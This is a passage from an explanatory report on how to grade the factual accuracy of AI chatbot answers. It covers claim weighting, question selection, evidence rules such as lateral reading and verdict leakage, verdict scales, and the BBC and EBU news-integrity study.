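Main claims were wrong about as often as supplementary ones. The evidence refuted 21.9% of the main claims it settled and 21.6% of the supplementary ones. Giving main claims extra weight would therefore hardly change the average score across this collection, but it could greatly change an individual answer's score. The error rates are out of date, since the pool included models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They also come from questions about misleading rumours, which are probably harder than most.

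The importance labels seem fairly reliable. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on importance for 96% of them and on factuality for 94%. But these are raw percentages from a small sample, and the new annotators received the passage used for the original judgement, which makes agreement on factuality easier.

Niwa and colleagues then tested six models as fact-checkers. Each model read a claim along with text from the web page the annotators had cited, and chose one of the three factuality labels. All six were less accurate on the main claims:

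| Model | All claims | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

The accuracy gap between main and supplementary claims was statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow, but could be chance for the other three. Both kinds of claims had nearly the same mix of labels, so that doesn't explain the gap. A plausible reason is that the main claims concern the rumour itself, where the evidence is more confusing, while the supplementary ones are often background facts. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was the least accurate of the top four on main claims. A developer who chooses an LLM judge by overall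 accuracy could therefore pick the one that makes the most mistakes on main claims, where mistakes matter most.

The results also depended on the evidence the models received. Niwa and colleagues scored these tests with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 with only the claim, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when they also received the exact passage that settled it. When they had to find that passage among up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well with several pages as with one, while the four smaller models differed widely.

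Although the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, stating the date changed scores by only up to 0.063. The change was significant for three of the six models in at least one test.

A judge applying a rubric has to see the question to decide which claims matter, but when Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, all four small models became much worse at judging the claims. LLM-jp-4 went from labelling 54% of claims as supported to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim in front of it. The two larger commercial models were affected much less. A developer can avoid the problem by labelling importance in one pass, with the question in view, and checking each claim on its own in a separate pass.

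### Giving the main claim more weight

One question in the benchmark asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Calling one is free, but one model answered that there is normally a fee. Suppose an answer makes that mistake and also contains nine correct supplementary claims, such as the number to dial. Nine of its ten claims are supported, so its factual precision is 90%. If the model adds ten trivial true claims, such as that Japan is in Asia, precision rises to 95%, even though the person who asked is no better informed.

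A grader can give each claim a weight:

weighted precision = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of checked claims

If the main claim has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, the original answer scores 9 ÷ 14, or 64%. That score is more sensible, but padding the answer with the ten trivial claims still raises it to 19 ÷ 24, or 79%.

Weights also make the score sensitive to repetition. If the original answer repeated its wrong conclusion in two more sentences and the grader counted each as a separate main claim, the score would fall to 9 ÷ 24, or 38%. The average answer in JSFactCheckBench had 2.8 main claims, so this would come up often.

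Another option is to score the main claims and the supplementary claims separately, then average the two scores. The main claims then make up half the mark however many there are:

| Scoring method | Original answer | With ten trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts once | 90% | 95% |
| Main claim has a weight of 5 | 64% | 79% |
| Main claims make up half the score | 50% | 50% |

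Under this method, padding can no longer hide a wrong answer to the question, though it can still hide a wrong supplementary claim. The rubric also needs a rule for answers that contain no main claim, since half of the formula would then have no input. Neither the half share nor the weight of 5 comes from data. A developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a wrong detail, and should publish that choice with the scores.

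A claim can be unimportant to the question and still be harmful. Someone might ask when paracetamol first went on sale and get the right year, followed by an unsafe maximum dose. The dose is supplementary by Niwa and colleagues' definition, but it could put the reader in hospital. A rubric that gives weight only to main claims would count it as a minor error, so the rater also needs a question about harm, like Full Fact's.

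### Choosing the questions

Even when a grader weighs the claims well, the result depends on which questions the model was asked. Two tests published in August 2026 used questions about false claims, and companies objected to both.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. The researchers wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, along the lines of "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the falsehood was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

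The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR judged the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence. To count as a debunk, an answer had to open by replying correctly or challenging the false premise, analyse the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reach the right conclusion. Muddled answers counted as failures.

One of those muddled answers shows why the main claim needs its own grade. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A grader who counted claims might have credited the caveat, but most readers would already have absorbed the false story.

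Google replied that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair objection to applying a one-quarter failure rate to all questions, but it doesn't affect comparisons between chatbots on the same questions, or NPR's finding that chatbots failed less often than traditional search results. Comparisons between the AI summaries on search pages are less reliable because they cover different sets of questions. Google's summary appeared for all but three queries and Bing's for fewer than half.

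The result also doesn't show progress since the previous year, because the earlier audit used different questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that chatbots in that audit repeated false information 35% of the time in August 2025. The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR asked everything in English, and cites research in which models described China's government more favourably when the researchers asked in Chinese.

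Full Fact's trial used claims that its own reporters were already checking. From February 2026, they wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors. For instance, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. All three gave the correct answer after the fact-check appeared.

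Readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors because Full Fact didn't report how many questions it had asked, and a single entry in its list can cover mistakes by several models. The charity also selected the questions through its usual process, and reporters first asked them before publishing their own fact-checks, when the models had the least information to use. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The trial is still good evidence that these versions could fail on breaking news, and asking again after publication showed that a published fact-check often helped.

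A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users get false information needs questions from ordinary users. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union used audience questions to test AI assistants on news. OpenAI also comes closer to this approach when it tests models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, but it deliberately selects hard cases when it tests them on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake.

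A sample of typical questions may include few or no dangerous ones. A developer who knows how common each kind is can test the two kinds separately and combine the results. Suppose 2% of real questions concern false rumours, and a model fails on 25% of those and 3% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.4%. Both rates are worth reporting, because the 25% alone would exaggerate the problem for the average user, while the overall rate alone would hide it from people asking about a war or an election.

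### A selection rule for a rubric

A rubric could borrow the magazine's thoroughness for the claims that matter most, and use random sampling for the rest:

1. Draw most questions at random from real use, and keep a separate set of high-risk questions. Publish where both came from and report their results separately.
2. Label each claim main, supplementary or irrelevant to the question, before anyone checks whether it is true.
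3. Check every main claim, and every other claim that could cause serious harm if someone believed it.
4. Check a few of the remaining claims, chosen at random and not because they look doubtful.
5. Report separate scores for the main claims and the random sample, and list any harmful errors individually.

An experienced fact-checker will naturally check the claim that sounds wrong. That is a good way to find errors, but in the fourth step it would bring back the selection problem. If a rater notices a suspicious claim outside the sample, they can check it and record any error without including it in the rate.

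Checking only some of an answer's claims can save money. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, so checking every claim in an average answer cost about $84. At the same price, checking its 2.8 main claims and three others would cost about $44, plus the cost of checking any other claims that could cause harm. The actual saving would be smaller, because someone still has to read the whole answer and label every claim.

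The rule also makes individual scores less certain. Checking three sampled claims in each of 1,000 answers would give 3,000 checked claims, enough to estimate a 20% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if errors cluster in the same answers. For a single answer, a developer can learn very little from three claims about the other five or six, so reliable scores for every answer would require checking more. Raters will also disagree about which claims could cause serious harm, and each disagreement will change which claims get checked. Developers would need to measure that disagreement separately by paying a second rater to review at least some answers.

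## What counts as evidence

A page that agrees with a claim may be copied from another page, published by a lobbying firm with a neutral-sounding name, or three years out of date. Fact-checkers have rules for these problems. Most also work for grading AI answers, though some require calling people by phone.

### The newsroom's rules

The best-known rule is to go to the primary source, meaning the record or person closest to the fact, because every retelling can drop a qualification or add a mistake. According to Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions*, the charity links every factual assertion to a primary source and, where possible, uses data tables and legal documents instead of press releases. Primary sources need checking too. The director of a Polish organisation told Warren and colleagues that a checker has to ask whether the data cover the right period, whether anyone has criticised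 the method, and whether someone has modified the figures.

Contacting the person who made the claim also helps fact-checkers avoid refuting something the person didn't mean. A politician who says crime has fallen may be thinking of a survey of victims, while the checker is looking at police records. A rater can't usefully question a chatbot, but can open the sources its answer cites.

Experts can help interpret difficult documents and may know which dataset would settle a question. A Ukrainian journalist in Warren and colleagues' study asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic.

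The links that let readers repeat a check also help colleagues review it. At Full Fact, a second researcher reviews every article before publication and can open the same sources instead of trusting the first researcher's account.

### When ten pages are one source

Checkers look for independent corroboration because any single source can be wrong. But pages that agree aren't always independent. Suppose a city opened its tram network in 1996, but a 2009 newspaper article gives the year as 1998, and nine travel sites copy the article. A rater who searches for the date will find ten pages that say 1998, nine of which copied it from the first.

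If reporters get a date wrong 10% of the time, a date that ten pages copy from one reporter still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If two reporters each looked up the date separately, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated. If both had called the same press officer, the chance that both were wrong could be close to 10% again.

When several pages report the same fact, the rater should trace them back to their sources and count how many people or records established it. Identical wording, a shared misspelling or the same odd detail suggests copying. An LLM judge that treats each search result as separate evidence will count copies as independent confirmation, as a careless rater would.

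### Lateral reading

To find out who is behind an unfamiliar website, fact-checkers leave it. They open new browser tabs and look for what other people have written about the site, a habit that researchers call lateral reading. The founding study is by Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, who watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. Participants could search however they liked and described their thinking aloud. The researchers scored their conclusions on three timed tasks:

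| Task | Maximum score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the American College of Pediatricians' site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judge the American Academy of Pediatrics' site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find out who is behind minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find and verify who paid for a lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

In the first task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two groups with similar names. The Academy is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The College, with perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references below the College's article, which made it look scholarly. One fact-checker spent eight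 seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name.

The minimum wage site also shows how several names can hide one source. It describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. One fact-checker found it on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying groups, and followed a link to a National Public Radio story in which a New York Times reporter described visiting the institute and seeing no sign of its office. Those are three well-known names, but the detail about the office comes from one reporter's visit.

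The students finished the lawsuit task fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. They often took the funder's name from a partisan site and stopped there. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking, then confirmed the name elsewhere. One historian went straight to a primary source and spent nearly three minutes in a court filing that didn't contain the funder's name. The rule about primary sources only works if the checker first thinks about which record would contain the answer.

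The groups were small, and two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Two of the three tasks also tested, in effect, whether people could find out who was behind a website, which is what lateral reading does best. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?* found that historians had successful approaches of their own to a disputed historical claim. The results are good evidence for looking up an unfamiliar publisher before reading its page closely, but they don't show that a quick search can replace reading a long technical report. Learning the habit doesn't take a career in journalism. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) found that first-year college students learned it in a course.

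### What each piece of evidence does

A newspaper article can prove that a rumour spread without proving that the rumour is true. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, built a scheme around this kind of difference. It sorts evidence by the role it plays in a fact-check:

| Role | What it covers |
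|---|---|
| Expert testimony | Judgements that carry weight because of the speaker's training or authority |
| Quantitative data and statistics | Figures that serve as proof, such as poll results and budgets |
| Official records | Laws, court rulings, contracts and institutional reports |
| Media record | Articles and posts showing that a claim appeared or circulated |
| Multimedia evidence | A photo, recording, screenshot or chart that is itself the proof |
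| Firsthand accounts | Testimony from people who saw or lived through the event |

The researchers had language models extract and sort the evidence in fact-checks of 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims. In both languages, checks with a "partially true" verdict relied most on experts and official records. German checks of false claims relied heavily on media records and multimedia, which makes sense if many of those claims involved doctored pictures and viral posts. The models worked from published articles, so the results leave out any evidence that a checker used but didn't mention.

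People don't always agree on what role a piece of evidence plays. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler set of types: quotation, statistic, document and context. Two annotators with fact-checking backgrounds chose the same type for 58% of items in one sample and 67% in another, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.44 and 0.56. In the first sample they disagreed mainly about "context". Raters can still record the role on a form, because doing so makes them think about what the evidence proves, but a developer shouldn't base a score on their choices.

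### Attribution and truth

AI answers often come with links, and a rater can ask two separate questions about each one. Attribution is whether the cited source supports the statement. Truth is whether the statement is correct. All four combinations occur:

| | The cited source supports it | The cited source doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | An answer names David Welch as the funder of the lawsuit in Wineburg and McGrew's third task, and cites a Washington Post article that confirms his role | The same answer cites a local television report that never mentions Welch |
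| **False** | An answer has thousands of African Americans fighting for the Confederacy, and cites a Virginia school textbook that made this claim | Meta AI credited the magazine *Le Point* with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers that it never published |

The textbook, *Our Virginia*, reached classrooms even though no evidence supports the claim. Its author told the Washington Post that she had done her research on the internet, where her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. A statement can be false even when every source in such a chain accurately repeats the one before it.

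Attribution rubrics go back to a standard called "attributable to identified sources". Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to this source, [statement]". The rater first decides whether the statement is understandable in context, then whether the source supports all of it.

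The standard deliberately does not cover whether the source is right. This makes the job manageable, because the rater needs to read only one document. But an answer that repeats an error from the Virginia textbook and cites the book will pass. *FActScore* has a similar limit, because it treats Wikipedia as correct. Raters who have to judge truth need to record attribution separately. Otherwise, a true claim whose link doesn't support it and a false claim whose link does may both be rated "partly right".

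### The date of a claim

"Petro Poroshenko is the president of Ukraine" was true in April 2019 and false in June, because Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office in May. Raters judge a claim as of its reference time, which is normally the date of the answer, unless the user asked about another time. A rater who ignores the reference time can mark an old answer wrong because someone else now holds the office, or mark a new answer correct because an outdated page supports it.

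The reference time doesn't settle whether the rater may use evidence that appeared after the answer. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak began to attract serious attention. The claim was about the same past event throughout, but people's knowledge of the evidence had changed.

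Lu and Setiawan argue that fact-checking systems should be judged on the evidence available when the claim was made. *RAEGNet* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fake news, accepts independent facts that came out later. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different questions. Later evidence is a fair test of whether an answer was true, but not of whether the model's confidence was justified, since a lucky guess would look like good judgement. The form should therefore record the date of the evidence as well as the reference time.

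Lu and Setiawan also measured how much hindsight helps. On true-or-false claims from the fact-check dataset AVeriTeC, a model was right 78.2% of the time with evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the model having less to read, because their date filter also removed many undated pages. Only 40% of the pieces of evidence had a publication date they trusted, so raters will often have to write "undated".

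### When the search finds the verdict

A rater or model that looks up a well-known claim may find a published fact-check with the verdict at the top. Researchers call this verdict leakage. It does little harm when a rater grading a real answer follows the fact-check's links to the evidence. But it ruins a test of an LLM judge, because a judge that copies the verdict scores as well as one that understands the evidence.

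The problem affects one of the largest studies of AI fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings, and compared the results on 6,137 claims. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "not enough information". Standard models working from memory had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search.

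The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o scored 0.27 without the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

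The results don't support such a strong conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the matching article was among the three closest 96% of the time, so the models were nearly always given the correct label. Web search also leaked verdicts. Without the summaries, the two GPT models with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 44% and 46% of their answers.

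Sahitaj and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens without the leak. They also used PolitiFact articles but removed sentences that stated the verdict. Their best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 when it only had to separate true from false, and 0.42 with five labels. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 0.39 and 0.10. The models and labels differ from those in DeVerna and colleagues' study, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the evidence clearly helped, much more with the basic verdict than with fine distinctions such as "half true" and "mostly true".

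Other studies differ on whether finding evidence or judging it is harder. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the results of a simple keyword search with evidence selected by annotators raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search found all the evidence for 226 of 228 claims, yet 56 of the system's 62 errors on such claims occurred when it had all the evidence. The system searched prepared collections where the evidence was easy to find. The most likely explanation is that better search helps until the evidence is found, and the remaining errors are errors of judgement. Developers can check whether a judge's errors come from search or judgement if they save the evidence it read along with its verdict.

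There are several ways to limit leakage, and each lets something through:

- **Block fact-checking sites.** *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) excluded more than 150 of them. Copies on other sites can still get through, so *RAEGNet* also removes reposts and near-identical pages.
- **Search only for pages older than the claim.** The numerical benchmark did this too, but Lu and Setiawan cite research in which search engines' date filters still returned later pages.
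- **Delete the verdict from the article.** *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used a language model to remove every sentence that stated or strongly implied a verdict. What remains is still evidence that a fact-checker chose in order to argue for a conclusion, so it may hint at the answer.

None of these methods helps if the model read the fact-check during training. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan hid the names in claims and gave a model no evidence. The share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it rejected more of those. Hiding names also removes information that a checker would need even if it had never seen the fact-check. For example, a claim about a new vaccine is impossible to judge without the words "Russia" and "COVID-19". But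 a model trained before the events showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that memory explains at least part of the drop.

### What is not online

Some evidence isn't on the open web. It may be in a paper archive, behind a paywall, or known only to the people who were in the room. Some of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed had abandoned claims for lack of information, even though they could phone people to ask. Others published an "unproven" verdict, because readers benefit from learning that a popular belief has no good data behind it.

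A rater with only a search engine will reach this point much sooner. Restricting raters to approved sites, such as the 1,397 web domains that Niwa and colleagues admitted, makes them more consistent but puts even more evidence out of reach. The rater should then ask what record would settle the claim and whether a search would have found it. If an answer says that a country's parliament passed a certain law last year, the law's absence from a complete official online register is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. But an empty search is almost no evidence against a claim that a village council rejected a car park in 1974.

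In the village case, the right label is "not enough information", with a note of what is missing and who probably has it. A developer could pay a few people to make phone calls about the main claims and the potentially harmful ones, and they could use the note to decide where to start.

Developers should report untraceable claims separately instead of counting them as false, because a search won't find a source for an invented quotation or for a real remark that nobody wrote down. If one model produces far more untraceable details than another on the same questions, the difference is worth investigating, even though no single detail proves fabrication.

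### Evidence fields for a rating form

Most of these rules can become fields on a form. Suppose a chatbot's answer of 3 March 2026 gives 1998 as the year Norvale's trams started running, and cites a travel site. A completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and reference time | Norvale's tram network opened in 1998; judged as of 3 March 2026 |
| Does the cited source support the claim? (fully, partly, no, could not open) | Fully |
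| Best evidence, with link and exact passage | City transport office's opening notice, second paragraph |
| Date of that evidence | May 1996 |
| Publisher, and what others say about it | Public body that runs the trams; local histories treat its records as reliable |
| Role of the evidence | Official record |
| Independent origins | Ten pages give 1998, all copied from one 2009 newspaper article; the notice is separate |
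| Published fact-check seen before deciding? | No |
| Searches tried | "Norvale tram opening", "Norvale tram 1996 notice" |
| Missing evidence, and who might have it | None |
| Verdict | Refuted |

The rater should fill in the attribution field before looking for other evidence, so that knowing the date is wrong doesn't affect how they judge the link. The field about published fact-checks lets a developer leave out claims that have them when using the ratings to test an LLM judge. For minor claims, the link, passage, date and verdict are probably enough, since filling in every field could take longer than the check itself.

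A developer can test the form by giving a second rater a completed copy with the verdict removed. If the second rater opens the same sources and reaches a different conclusion, the two disagree about what the evidence means. If the second rater can't find the passage the first one relied on, the first one didn't record enough.

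## Verdict scales and the rubrics journalists wrote for AI answers

A statement can be true word for word and still leave most readers believing something false. In 2025, journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to study only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would think climate change had intensified 11% of the disasters studied, when the share was 86%.

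The example comes from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Strictly speaking, the word "analyzed" makes ChatGPT's sentence false. A small edit makes it accurate and just as misleading: "Researchers recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024 and found that climate change had intensified 25 of them." The verdict on the edited sentence depends on the checker's scale:

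| Scale | Likely verdict on the edited sentence |
|---|---|
| PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter | Mostly True, Half True or Mostly False |
| The Washington Post's Pinocchios | Two or three Pinocchios |
| Written conclusion with no rating | "Researchers could study only 29 of the 219 disasters, and climate change had intensified 25 of those." |
| Supported, refuted or not enough information | Supported |
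| The same three labels plus one for cherry-picking | Cherry-picking |

### What each scale can express

PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Three of them could fit the edited sentence. Mostly True is for accurate statements that need clarification, Half True is for "partially accurate" statements that leave out important details, and Mostly False is for statements that contain an element of truth but omit critical facts. The editors would have to decide how much the missing fact matters. The choice was easier under an early description of the scale by PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, which defined a Half True statement as one that is "accurate but leaves out important details". That describes the edited sentence exactly. The later change to "partially accurate" left fully accurate but misleading statements without an obvious label.

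At the bottom of the scale, False and Pants on Fire both mean that the statement isn't accurate, and Pants on Fire adds that it is ridiculous. The difference between the two ratings doesn't measure how far the statement is from the truth or how much damage it could do.

The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which Glenn Kessler wrote until 2025, gave misleading statements between one and four Pinocchios. One was for selective telling of the truth without outright falsehood. Two covered significant omissions, with or without a factual error, and three could cover a technically correct statement that was badly out of context. Four were for what the column called "whoppers". Because omissions counted at every level below the top, the scale handled the edited sentence better than PolitiFact's, but a reader who saw only three Pinocchios couldn't tell whether the speaker had given a wrong number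 or left out an important one.

Full Fact publishes a written conclusion with no rating. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the UK was "the joint fastest growing in the G7". The verdict in Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘joint fastest’ growth in the G7?* (2026) is one sentence saying that the American economy has grown faster, both in the latest quarter and in 2026 so far. Burnham hadn't specified a period, and Full Fact had asked his office which one he meant. A written verdict can cover both likely meanings, but readers couldn't tell from a rating of "false" which one the checker had tested.

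Most datasets for training and testing automatic fact-checkers use three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. These describe the relation between a claim and some evidence, so an accurate but misleading sentence is labeled "supported". The AVeriTeC dataset adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. This label covers the misleading sentence, but it also covers claims on which good sources disagree, which is a different problem.

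None of PolitiFact's six ratings means "not enough information." PolitiFact can manage without one because its editors can drop a claim they can't settle, unlike a rater who has to grade every claim in an answer.

### For and against ratings

Brooks Jackson, who co-founded the American site FactCheck.org, criticised "inflexible rating systems" like PolitiFact's as too subjective. Adair replied in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), conceding that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective and even calling the Truth-O-Meter a gimmick. But Adair argued that a rating tells the result to the many people who won't read a 1,000-word article, and that the ratings are less arbitrary than they look because each is based on thorough research and a detailed method.

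That is a reasonable defence for a news site, where the article is one click away. A developer who grades thousands of AI answers has a stronger reason to want ratings, since nobody can average written conclusions. But a single scale can also do the developer more harm. Suppose one answer gets one of its two facts wrong, and another gets both right but leaves out a third that changes their meaning. Both might earn "Half True". The first answer needs a correction and the second needs an addition, but a model that receives the same score for both gets no information about which change to make.

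Jackson's word "inflexible" therefore describes a worse problem for AI grading than subjectivity. Better definitions can reduce subjectivity, but they can't make one number represent two different faults. One solution is to score each kind of fault separately and ask the rater to explain any serious one in a sentence, which is roughly what the BBC and the EBU did.

### The BBC and EBU study

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both.

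The organisers hid which assistant had written each answer, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the journalist | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy | Are the facts and direct quotations right? | 20% |
| Context | Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer? | 14% |
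| Opinion and fact | Is it clear which is which? | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Does the answer add opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster? | 6% of answers that used its content |
| Any of these | | 45% |

For each criterion, the journalist chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. In an answer to Czech Radio, for instance, Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor permits it. For sourcing, however, any answer without a direct link counted as having a significant issue, even if it was entirely accurate.

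This rule helps explain Gemini's results. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing issue in 72%, while the other three assistants had a significant issue of some kind in 30% to 37% of theirs. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would fall from 45% to about 34%. Yet on the general accuracy question, which left quotations aside, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues, at 14%, and ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%. A reader who saw only the overall figures might conclude that Gemini got the most facts wrong.

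The wording of the questions may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", but people who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually name a preferred broadcaster. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited the broadcaster with information but either didn't link to it or linked to a different source. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request only in how it worded its answers.

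The graders also had an interest in the outcome. They were judging how AI companies' products treated their own employers' journalism, and the study's foreword calls for publishers to have more control over how those companies use their content. The graders couldn't see the assistants' names, so they couldn't favour one assistant over another, but they could still be strict with all of them.

### How reliable the grades are

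One broadcaster found significant issues in 26% of the answers it graded and another in 67%. Each graded answers to its own requests, mostly in its own language, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the graders' strictness and how much from the answers. The organisers used written and video briefings, definitions and examples of each level to try to keep standards consistent. But the methodology appendix gives no agreement statistic, and without a set of answers that several broadcasters graded, nobody can tell how well the briefings worked.

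After the grading, staff at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue to confirm that the journalist had evidence for it and had put it under the right criterion. A central team then checked them again. These checks catch false alarms but not the serious errors that the journalist missed, so they can make the reported rate of serious problems less accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a serious problem, and the journalists find 340 of them and wrongly flag 60 good answers. The mistakes cancel out, and the reported rate is the correct 40%. Rechecking removes the 60 false alarms and lowers the rate to 34%. To avoid this, a second person should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed.

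The journalists probably missed some errors, because the answers were hard to check. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. An evaluator at the Swiss broadcaster SRF found it nearly impossible to verify ChatGPT's figures on Chinese exports, many of which weren't in either of the two sources it cited. Even so, the journalists chose "don't know" for general accuracy on only 41 of the 2,709 answers, or 1.5%. The grades alone don't show whether they resolved nearly every doubt or some of them passed claims they couldn't refute.

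A similar BBC study six months earlier allows a rough comparison. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop that large. But the broadcasters had to agree on the later study's questions well in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That could account for part of the improvement. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

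### A list of 38 faults

Alongside the study, the broadcasters published a list of what had gone wrong in the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the faults into 38 types in seven groups, each with a definition and at least one real example:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Copilot gave NATO 30 members, from a 2023 article, when it had 32 |
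| Direct quotations | 4 | Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks |
| Context | 3 | ChatGPT left out that researchers had studied only 29 of the 219 disasters |
| Opinion and fact | 2 | Copilot presented the White House's account of its tariffs as fact |
| Editorialisation | 1 | ChatGPT called Trump's methods "simplistic" and cited a broadcaster that hadn't used the word |
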